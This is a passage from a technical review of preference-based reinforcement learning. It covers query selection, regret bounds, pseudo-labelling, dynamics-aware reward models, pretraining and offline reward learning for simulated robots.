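Zhou and Biyik (2026) extended the Bayesian approach to neural networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their reward models had two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 weights for Hopper's eleven state variables. A Gaussian distribution over all of these weights would need a table of 25 million covariances, which describe how uncertainty in each weight relates to uncertainty in the others.

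Their method, PreferenceEKF, allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions:

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the network's weights, $z$ contains 200 numbers, and $A$ converts one to the other. To find $A$, the program trains the network on eight answered queries for 420 steps, records how the weights move, and extracts the main directions of movement. The weights at the end of this training serve as the starting point $\theta_*$. Because $z$ has 200 numbers, the covariance matrix shrinks to 200 × 200, or 40,000, entries.

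After each new answer, the program updates its Gaussian belief about $z$ with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The teacher's answer $y$ plays the part of the measurement. The filter compares it with the predicted probability $\hat p$ and shifts the mean $\mu$ of the belief:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K\,(y - \hat p)$$

The gain $K$ is larger in directions where the belief is uncertain and where a change in $z$ would alter the prediction. The prediction's sensitivity is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has less effect than one might expect. This reduces the harm from a teacher's mistakes but also slows correction of the model's own confident errors.

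The filter updates the belief using only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble normally retrains on all the answers so far. The program then draws 100 values of $z$, turns each into a complete reward network, and uses the 100 networks to calculate the information gain of each candidate pair.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 recorded datasets from D4RL. The program chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and a scripted teacher answered them, making mistakes roughly 5 to 15% of the time. They measured how well the reward model predicted answers to 3,000 other queries, using the log-likelihood averaged over the learning curve. With an ensemble of five networks, choosing queries by information gain instead of at random improved this average by 0.12, a clear difference. With PreferenceEKF the improvement was 0.01 ($p = 0.077$), so they concluded that active selection had not beaten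 random selection.

PreferenceEKF with chosen queries was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries. By subtraction, PreferenceEKF with random queries was about 0.04 ahead of that same ensemble. Learning better from the answers therefore helped more than choosing the questions, and left less room for improvement from choosing them. PreferenceEKF also ran about five times as fast as the ensemble.

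Information gain was the best of the selection rules in these tests. PreferenceEKF did no better with entropy or disagreement than with random queries. Active selection didn't help any method when the answers were crowdsourced. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the respondents had different preferences, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent.

The more accurate reward models did not produce better policies. Zhou and Biyik used the models to train policies offline on the same 12 datasets, and the policies all performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward. Offline algorithms can sometimes do well while largely ignoring the reward, for example by copying a dataset of expert behaviour, so the comparison may miss real differences between the reward models. More generally, Zhou and Biyik measured accuracy across the whole pool of pairs, and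 a policy may not need most of that accuracy.

### Tests during policy training

The evidence from robots that learn while the teacher answers is also mixed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared selecting queries by ensemble disagreement with selecting them at random, and random selection did better on some tasks. They described variance across the ensemble as a crude approximation to the expected value of the information in an answer, which they would ideally have used.

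A plausible reason for the harm is that the networks' predictions differ most on strange behaviour. If Hopper occasionally lands upside down with its leg in the air, three networks that weren't trained on such landings may give them very different rewards. The teacher then answers several questions about accidents that a competent policy would never have.

PEBBLE compared uniform, entropy-based and disagreement-based sampling. On the walking quadruped, the entropy and disagreement methods both beat uniform sampling. They gave no additional benefit on Walker and the running cheetah, which are easier to control.

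For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs for each rule. Entropy and disagreement again did best. Coverage was no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. Combining it with an uncertainty rule didn't improve on uncertainty alone. Coverage may have done poorly partly because of how distance was measured. With 50-step segments, each pair is represented by several thousand numbers, and two identical gaits half a stride out of step can be far apart by this measure.

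Lee and colleagues also let the scripted teacher declare a tie when two segments had similar total rewards. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules and still led to better walking. A tie is evidently informative unless every model has already predicted it correctly.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment comparing the effect of query selection with that of clip length. A simulated cheetah was trained for two scripted teachers with conflicting preferences, one for speed and the other for a slow, energy-saving gait. The method learns a separate reward model for each teacher and a set of policies that balance the two differently. By default it picks queries uniformly. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave a consistent but small improvement.

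With 300 queries per teacher, policies trained with clips of 1 or 35 steps improved faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 environment steps. Policies trained with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues concluded that how much behaviour each query shows matters significantly more than which segments the program selects.

That conclusion holds per query, but longer clips take the teacher more time to watch, while selecting from a larger pool adds no viewing time. The experiment also covers only one task and one selection rule, entropy, which doesn't distinguish a pair whose answer would settle a disagreement from a pair where either answer is equally likely. The default program draws its pairs from experience the robot collected while exploring, before it had learned anything from the teachers.

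### Queries that don't match the policy

Hu and colleagues argue that the reward model only needs to be accurate for behaviour the policy currently produces or might soon produce. The usual selection rules therefore have the wrong objective, because they are meant to improve the reward model everywhere. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch query-policy misalignment.

In one experiment, a point moved across a square towards a goal. A scripted teacher answered eight queries in total, each comparing two segments of five moves, and preferred segments closer to the goal. With both uniform sampling and disagreement, PEBBLE often selected segments from regions that the current policy no longer visited. The teacher's correct answers improved the reward model in those regions but did little to help the policy choose its next move. When queries were limited to recent segments, the policy learned to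 reach the goal more efficiently.

The same thing happens with simulated robots. On two Walker tasks and the running cheetah, Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher for queries about recent segments, which is almost inevitable because recent segments come from nearly the same policy. The stronger evidence is that performance improved considerably when Hu and colleagues changed only the source of PEBBLE's queries.

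Their full method, QPA, short for query-policy alignment, makes two main changes to PEBBLE:

- **Recent queries.** The program picks pairs at random from the latest ten episodes on most tasks, instead of searching the latest 100 for disagreement. On Walker, feedback sessions are 20,000 steps apart, or 20 episodes. All ten episodes therefore come from after the last change to the reward model, while PEBBLE's 100 go back through five sessions.
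- **Hybrid replay.** Half of each training batch for the critic and policy comes from those recent episodes and half from the entire replay buffer. Once the teacher has answered the last query, training returns to ordinary uniform sampling.

QPA also needs only one reward network, because it doesn't measure disagreement. To get more training data from each label, it cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each answered pair and gives them all the teacher's original answer.

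#### The error bound

Hu and colleagues support the two changes with a bound on the critic's error. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, over the states and actions that the current policy produces. Suppose also that, over the same states and actions, the critic's estimate of the return under the learned reward is wrong by at most $\alpha$ on average. Then the average difference between the critic's estimate and the true value is at most

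$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

The bound on the error in the estimated values has two parts. The critic's own error contributes $\alpha$. The reward error contributes $\varepsilon$ at the current step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ at the next, $\gamma^2\varepsilon$ at the one after, and so on, which adds up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $100\varepsilon + \alpha$, so an average reward error of 0.01 can shift the estimated values by 1. Recent queries reduce $\varepsilon$, and hybrid replay reduces $\alpha$. Reward errors in states that the policy never visits don't affect the bound.

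Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition, and it is limited as a justification. The series assumes that states one step later have the same distribution as the current states. That is roughly true of a robot in a steady gait but not of one getting up from the floor. More importantly, the bound covers only the actions the policy already takes. To improve, the policy has to shift to other actions, and the errors for those could be large.

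The policy's randomness probably makes up for some of this. SAC samples actions near its most likely ones, so recent episodes contain small variations for the teacher to compare. When Hu and colleagues removed SAC's bonus for randomness, QPA performed worse.

#### Results

The table gives final scores with standard deviations over five runs, for a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The last three rows are success rates on robot-arm tasks. The last column is the baseline, SAC trained on the true reward.

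| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
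| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

QPA scored higher than PEBBLE on every task, and twice as high on the two Walker tasks. In walking, QPA scored 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150, which suggests that QPA needs less than half as many queries. The differences on the robot arm are small compared with the variation between runs, and five runs are too few to establish them.

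The table compares complete methods, so not all of the gain comes from better queries. When Hu and colleagues added the components to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the full improvement also required hybrid replay. The shorter pairs helped on most tasks but not all.

Other tests support the emphasis on recent behaviour. Performance fell when the program took 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole buffer to look for better behaviour to ask about. Extending the recent set from 10 episodes to 50 removed the benefit on the running quadruped. A set of only five episodes didn't always help either, possibly because its segments are too similar for comparisons between them to provide much information. Ten episodes was a compromise between recency and variety that worked on most of the locomotion tasks.

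Hu and colleagues also answered 100 queries themselves for the running cheetah, split between two people, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The cheetah trained by people moved more naturally than the one trained by a scripted teacher, which sometimes rolled over while running. The task's reward depends only on forward speed, so the scripted teacher, unlike the people, ranked a cheetah sliding forward on its back above one standing still.

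These results help explain why choosing pairs by disagreement performed so unevenly in earlier experiments. An uncertain pair is useful if it concerns behaviour that the policy is likely to repeat, and the usual selection rules don't account for this. On-policy methods avoid most of the problem because their queries come from fresh experience. But Christiano and colleagues used an on-policy method and still found that disagreement sometimes hurt, so misalignment can't be the whole explanation. QPA's experiments also didn't test choosing by disagreement or information gain within the recent episodes.

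### Guarantees for a linear reward

None of these results guarantees that a robot will eventually learn what the teacher wants. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the teacher compares whole runs according to the Bradley–Terry model.

The difficulty is that a robot can't show the teacher any run it likes. It first has to learn a policy that produces the run. Earlier algorithms with guarantees looked for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative, and that search is computationally intractable even in problems with a short list of states. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the search with a random draw. Each round has four steps:

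1. Fit the reward weights to all the answers so far, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta$.
2. Draw a random set of weights from a Gaussian distribution around $\hat\theta$. The distribution is wide in directions that past comparisons have hardly tested.
3. Train a policy on the reward with the drawn weights, using any reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably gets close to the best policy.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and ask the teacher which run is better.

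The width of the distribution comes from a matrix that accumulates the feature differences $x_i$ between the runs compared so far:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The covariance of the draw is proportional to $V^{-1}$. If no comparison has yet involved a difference in energy use, for example, the drawn weight for energy will vary widely from round to round. Some policies will then save energy and others will waste it, and the program can learn the weight from the teacher's answers. The program thus finds informative comparisons without calculating how informative each would be.

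The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total shortfall over $T$ rounds between the best possible policy and the average of the two policies shown to the teacher. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret} \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\kappa\, d^{3}\, T \log^{3}(dT/\delta)}\right).$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by about 2.8.

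The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a comparison with an obvious answer reveals about the size of the difference. If scores can differ by up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150 and the regret bound is multiplied by 12. If they can differ by up to 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and the bound is multiplied by 148. These are worst-case figures, but they support comparing segments of similar quality.

The same algorithm has a variant for people who care only about the final policy. It draws the weights around zero instead of around the estimate, so it explores without trying to perform well in the meantime. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues bound the shortfall of the policy it returns.

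Asking for an answer after training each new policy would be impractical, so another version collects a batch of runs before it updates the reward. It then selects comparisons by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the measurements that reduce uncertainty fastest. A standard greedy rule of this type picks the pair with the largest $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$, which is the pair that differs most in directions left uncertain by previous comparisons. Several people can answer a batch at the same time. In experiments, this version performed about as well as the original with significantly fewer queries.

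The guarantees don't extend to PEBBLE or QPA, whose reward models are neural networks and whose policies are still improving when the teacher sees them. Like QPA, though, the algorithm always queries the teacher about the latest behaviour.

### When to ask

A program also has to divide its query budget over training. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules for PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs each. A uniform schedule keeps the number of queries the same in every session. A decreasing schedule makes the number at step $t$ roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$, where $T$ is the length of an episode, and an increasing schedule makes it proportional to $(T+t)/T$. For the same total, the decreasing schedule doubled the size of the first session and the increasing schedule halved it.

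Neither alternative did much better than the uniform schedule in most environments. The advantages of early and late answers may roughly cancel out. Lee and colleagues suggest a schedule that adapts to the robot's progress might do better than a fixed formula.

Christiano and colleagues tried asking all their queries at the start of training and failed, which shows that queries need to be spread over training to some extent. Stopping too soon can also limit what a robot learns. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on the quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, then stagnated after the last query. When the teacher kept answering throughout training, QPA finished ahead of SAC on the running task. But Hu and colleagues also increased the total number of answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of asking later from the benefit of asking more.

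## Training the reward model when labels are few

In a typical experiment, Walker trains for 500,000 steps. If the teacher answers 100 queries, each comparing two 50-step segments, it sees at most 10,000 of those steps. At least 98% of the robot's experience therefore has no label, however well the program chooses its queries. Several methods also train the reward model on this unlabeled experience or learn more from each answer. Others start with data collected before the first query. Most of these methods build on PEBBLE, and nearly all the evidence comes from scripted teachers.

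### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

The reward model itself can supply extra labels. For every pair the teacher answers, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, draw ten unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer. The model predicts which segment the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program treats the prediction as an answer, called a pseudo-label, and adds it to the loss:

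$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

Both terms are the usual cross-entropy. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and the model gives the first segment a 0.995 chance of winning, which corresponds to a score lead of 5.3 points. The pair enters the training set with the first segment labeled as the winner. The loss is only $-\ln 0.995 = 0.005$, but widening the lead lowers it further, so the next prediction may be 0.996. The calculation is the same whichever segment is actually better. If the first segment shows Hopper diving forward at speed, training slightly raises the dive's score relative to the other segment. The same network scores every other dive, so more pairs containing dives may then pass the threshold.

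A teacher's label would strongly correct this error. If the teacher chose the second segment, the slope of the loss would be 0.995, which is 199 times the slope of 0.005 from the false pseudo-label on the same pair. But SURF is unlikely to query this pair, because it chooses queries by how much its three networks disagree, and here all three predict 0.995.

A threshold of 0.99 is also less strict than it sounds. It requires one segment's total predicted reward to exceed the other's by 4.6. Over 50 steps, that is an average difference of only 0.09 per step, and the networks' rewards range from −1 to 1. On Walker with 100 queries, thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 worked about equally well, and 0.95 was worse.

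SURF's other addition is temporal cropping. It cuts a shorter clip from each segment in a pair and keeps the teacher's original answer. The two clips have the same length but different starting points. QPA later used a similar method. Cropping relies on the teacher giving the same answer for the shorter clips, but that answer could change if the crop removes what decided the comparison, such as a fall.

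Cropping also makes pseudo-labels more useful, because the label comes from the full pair but the model trains on the cropped pair. A model that assigns the pseudo-label a probability of 99.5% on the full pair may assign it only 90% on the cropped pair. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit then has a magnitude of 0.1 instead of 0.005, so the example changes the model more.

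On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched the true-reward baseline with 400 queries, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF also matched the baseline on three of the other five arm tasks. On Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gain was larger with 50 or 100 queries than with 200 or 400. All these results are averages of five runs.

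### Judging the reward by its effect on the critic

Normally the teacher's answers train only the reward model, and the critic then learns from the rewards. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, use the same answers a second time, to check the critic. If the critic is any good, it should give a higher value to the start of the segment that the teacher preferred. They therefore put the critic's value for the first step into the Bradley–Terry formula, in place of the summed rewards:

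$$P_Q[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{Q(s^1_0,\,a^1_0)}}{e^{Q(s^1_0,\,a^1_0)} + e^{Q(s^2_0,\,a^2_0)}}$$

Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the program adjusts the reward model as follows:

1. Copy the critic and give the copy one ordinary update, using the current rewards.
2. Predict the teacher's past answers with the updated copy, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if the rewards in step 1 had been slightly different, and change the reward model in the direction that lowers it.
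4. Discard the copy, then update the real critic and the policy with the new rewards.

If a higher reward for crouching would have made the copy agree better with the teacher, the reward for crouching goes up. The reward model also continues to train on the ordinary preference loss, which keeps it consistent with the answers.

The method's weak point is that it uses one value to represent a whole segment. $Q(s_0,a_0)$ estimates the return from taking the first action and then following the current policy, including long after the segment ends, whereas the segment may show an older policy behaving differently. Two segments with the same first state and action get the same value even if they end differently, so this loss can't tell them apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate good actions from bad ones within a trajectory. It also risks circularity, because the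 critic depends on the policy and the critic's errors can affect the reward.

Meta-Reward-Net outperformed PEBBLE and SURF over ten runs with 100 queries on Walker, the running cheetah and two arm tasks. It also outperformed them on harder tasks with budgets of 700 to 10,000 queries. Liu and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 queries on Walker and a door-opening task, and the performance gap between the methods shrank as the budget grew.

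The Meta-Reward-Net paper attributes the method's gain over PEBBLE to a more accurate critic, but its measurements support this only weakly. On Walker, the critic's mean squared error was 0.12 (standard deviation 0.04) with PEBBLE, 0.10 (standard deviation 0.02) with Meta-Reward-Net and 0.07 with the true reward.

### Learning the dynamics first

If a reward network learns only from 50 preference labels, it must use them to work out both how the robot's body works and what the teacher wants. It can instead learn how the body works from the robot's own experience, which needs no labels. REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) is based on this idea. It first appeared in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024)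 reports fuller experiments.

REED encodes each state-action pair as a vector $z$, and a small network predicts the encoding of the next state from $z$. Training on this prediction task uses every transition in the buffer. A single linear layer then computes the reward from $z$. Actions with similar consequences should end up with similar vectors, so a preference label for one also changes the reward for the others. REED updates the vectors before it selects queries, so the latest experience also affects which pairs the teacher sees.

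There are two versions of the added loss. The distillation version compares the prediction $\hat y$ with the actual next state's encoding $y$, which it holds fixed during the update:

$$L = -\cos(\hat y, y)$$

The network can reach the best possible cosine, 1, by giving every state the same encoding. This is called collapse, and it often happened on Meta-World, where observations are very similar. The contrastive version is instead trained to pick out the true next state from a batch of others, which is impossible if they all have the same encoding.

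Metcalf and colleagues compared SURF and Meta-Reward-Net with REED. They used a scripted teacher that made no errors and did ten runs per entry. The scores below are normalised returns averaged over all of training, so a slow start lowers them even if the final policy is good.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
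| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | collapsed | 0.49 |
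| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED needs a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE. On the quadruped, this holds for the distillation version of REED, which scored higher with 50 labels than PEBBLE did with 500. REED with 50 labels came close to PEBBLE with 500 on Walker (0.66 against 0.74) and the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86), which is still a large saving in labels. The gains on Meta-World are smaller and less consistent.

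Metcalf and colleagues tested whether an extra training task that doesn't involve dynamics could also help, by stopping the network from memorising a few answers. They trained on camera images and replaced the prediction task with one based on altered copies of the images. On Walker with 50 answers, the replacement task barely changed PEBBLE's score, which went from 5.5% to 5.6% of the true-reward level. Learning the dynamics therefore seems to matter when labels are scarce.

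REED works less well when the buffer contains little variety, because the network then overfits the prediction task. It also helps PrefPPO less than it helps PEBBLE, because PrefPPO learns slowly and keeps producing similar behaviour.

### Giving important steps more of the credit

A world model can also help to divide the credit within a segment. Hindsight PRIOR, the 2024 method that shares out a segment's score by importance, trains a transformer to predict the next state and reads off how much attention it pays to each earlier step. If $\alpha_t$ is that attention and $\hat R$ the segment's predicted score, the full loss for a segment of $k$ steps is

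$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_t \left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat R\right)^2.$$

In a ten-step segment with a score of 2.0, a step with 40% of the attention gets a target of 0.8, and the other nine share the remaining 1.2. In a segment with a score of −2.0, the same step gets −0.8. An important step in a bad segment therefore gets a large share of the negative score, even if it was the one thing the robot did well. The targets also depend on the additive constant in the reward, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 0.2 to every reward raises the score from −2.0 to zero, which makes all ten targets zero.

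*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* reports that its method's score, averaged over training, was 0.66 across six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE. Across three locomotion tasks, the method averaged 0.59 and PEBBLE 0.48, but on the quadruped it did not improve on PEBBLE, scoring 0.65 against 0.66. The budgets were 400 to 10,000 queries for the Meta-World tasks and 100 or 1,000 for locomotion.

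Giving every step an equal share did about as well as plain PEBBLE, so most of the improvement comes from the importance weights. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ very large, the robot learned nothing, which makes sense because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the second term perfectly. Adding SURF gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone, perhaps because both methods make up for the same shortage of labels.

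Search-based credit assignment, the 2025 method that puts such weights inside the preference loss, has since done better than sharing out the score.

### Starting from other tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer answers about doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pre-train the reward model on earlier tasks with MAML, a method of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Ordinary pre-training would look for one reward that fits all the old tasks tolerably well. MAML looks for starting weights $\psi$ that fit each task well after a small amount of further training:

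$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

Here $D_i$ contains the answers for old task $i$, and the bracketed expression is the weights after one training step on those answers. When a new task begins, the program collects some answers and starts training from $\psi$. After each feedback session, it resets the weights to $\psi$ and retrains on all the answers so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried continuing from the latest weights, which was generally better than PEBBLE but worse than resetting.

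"Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL" pretrains a reward model on preference data from earlier tasks, then adapts it to new ones. The paper tests this method on six new Meta-World tasks with a twentieth of the queries used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch. For opening a drawer, that meant 1,250 queries instead of 25,000. The simulated robot solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few queries. In a separate test, a simulated cheetah learned to run at a new target speed from about 100 queries, and PEBBLE couldn't match it with 1,000.

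Pre-training reduces the number of labels needed for the new task, but it used 1.5 million labels itself, from ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 queries per variation. A program generated these labels from known rewards. At three to five seconds per label, a person would have needed between 1,250 and 2,100 hours. The method therefore suits a laboratory that already has many tasks with written rewards, and it assumes that the new task resembles them.

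When a new task differs too much from the pre-training tasks, learning the reward from scratch may be better. A milder form of this problem appeared when a person taught a robot arm to close a door. The arm can close the door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE, which learned its reward from scratch, made some progress, probably this way. The pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which is harder.

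Pre-training did help human teachers in other tests. Four people each gave 48 answers to train an arm to reach a target, and all four got better results with pre-training. On the Meta-World tasks, the human teacher skipped fewer queries and made fewer mistakes, probably because the robot soon began handling the objects and the clips were easier to tell apart.

Hejna and Sadigh also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. The arm's average distance from the target ranged from 5.6 to 18.8 cm with their method, compared with 10.5 to 28.0 cm with PEBBLE. Their limits for success were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing a block, so their method's average distance exceeded the limit for every target.

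### Starting from bad behaviour

When good data from related tasks is hard to find, a reward model can first learn from bad data, which any robot can produce. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) let the robot act at random for 50,000 steps and label every step with the lowest reward the task can give. Their method, SDP, trains the reward model to predict these labels with a squared-error loss before asking the teacher for any preferences.

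The same steps then go into the replay buffer, and the policy trains on them briefly while collecting new experience. The first queries come only from the new experience, so the teacher doesn't have to label uncoordinated movement as bad.

Some of the labels are slightly too low, since even a robot acting at random occasionally does something useful. SDP assumes that the true rewards are close enough to the minimum for this not to matter, and Muslimani and Taylor found that the bias was low in their tests. The bias could be higher for an arm that often touches the right object by chance, because the reward model would start out giving contact the minimum reward. A task like the backflip also has no known minimum reward, so someone has to choose a low value for the labels.

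Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks each. In 23 of the 36 combinations, it significantly improved either the final performance or the area under the learning curve, and it never made either significantly worse. With two measures tested at the 5% level, chance alone would produce fewer than four such improvements. SDP requires 50,000 extra environment steps, a tenth of a standard Walker run. It helped less with only 5,000 random steps.

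SDP also has better evidence from human users than most of these methods. Sixteen people, twelve of them with a background in AI, gave 40 answers to teach a pendulum to swing up or 48 to teach a cart to swing up a pole. On both tasks, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. Muslimani and Taylor chose easy tasks to keep each session to between an hour and an hour and a half. Of the 45 papers on preference learning they surveyed from 2012 to 2024, fewer than half had tested their method on anyone but the authors.

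### Which gains have held up

Later comparisons have not consistently found SURF and Meta-Reward-Net to be better than PEBBLE. In Verma and Metcalf's experiments on Meta-World, PEBBLE and SURF both averaged 0.56 and Meta-Reward-Net averaged 0.55. On locomotion, SURF averaged 0.55 and Meta-Reward-Net 0.53, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. Muslimani and Taylor found PEBBLE comparable to both across their nine tasks.

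The results for SURF vary even on the same robot. On Walker with 100 queries, Verma and Metcalf found a clear gain, from 0.46 to 0.66, which agrees with the original experiments, but Liu and colleagues found almost no difference. On the cheetah, Metcalf and colleagues found that SURF helped with 50 queries and did considerable harm with 500, possibly because pseudo-labels add less once the teacher has given plenty of answers, while incorrect ones still mislead the model.

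*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) benchmarks SURF on fixed datasets and again reports mixed results. SURF improves on a plain reward model for Meta-World and Walker but does worse on Hopper. The paper's own method also adds pseudo-labels, but infers them by optimal transport, a technique for matching one set of data to another. In principle, this keeps the reward model from confirming its own predictions, though a bad match can also produce a wrong label.

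Pre-training on other tasks raises the question of whether to include the earlier data when counting how many labels a method needs. *UBP2* (2026) criticises few-shot methods for depending on pre-trained rewards, and instead learns both the reward and a dynamics model from scratch during the task. PrefO2O, also from 2026, copies labels from old tasks so that the new one needs none. The labels used for pre-training should count if a robot will learn only one task, but they add little to the number per task if it goes on to learn hundreds.

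## Learning a reward from a fixed dataset

Offline methods learn only from previously recorded behaviour, which may have been collected before anyone chose the robot's task. Learning takes no new environment steps, which is useful for physical robots because a partly trained policy can damage them. But this also means that no action can be tried during learning to check whether the reward model scored it correctly.

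### A single labelling pass

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the usual pipeline. Their method, OPRL, works as follows:

1. Cut segments from the recorded runs and ask the teacher to compare pairs of them.
2. Fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The program can alternate between these two steps, using the current model to choose the next pair.
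3. Use the finished model to compute a reward for every transition in the dataset.
4. Train a policy on the labelled dataset with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

The third step happens only once, whereas PEBBLE relabels its buffer after every feedback session. The critic also learns from a single version of the reward, so it doesn't have to correct values learned from earlier versions.

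The drawback is that the teacher never sees what the policy does with the reward. In online training, the teacher can reject a mistake like Hopper's dive when it appears in the next clips, but in offline training the mistake stays in the reward until someone runs the policy on the robot. The offline algorithm therefore has to be conservative about anything the recordings don't cover.

### How implicit Q-learning avoids unseen actions

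An ordinary critic's targets include the value of a next action chosen by the learner. The robot may never have taken that action in a similar state, so its value may be a guess. Because the learner favors actions with high estimated values, it tends to choose ones whose values are overestimated. Online, the robot soon tries these actions, and the new data correct the critic. With a fixed dataset, there are no new data to correct the error, and it spreads to the values of earlier states.

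Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the critic about an action outside the dataset. Their algorithm, IQL, trains a state value $V(s)$ alongside $Q(s,a)$, with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb E\left[\,\lvert \tau - \mathbb 1(u<0)\rvert\, u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The actions $a$ all come from the recorded data. If $\tau$ is 0.5, $V$ learns the average value of the recorded actions. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves up towards the value of the best recorded actions. Statisticians call the value that $V$ learns an expectile.

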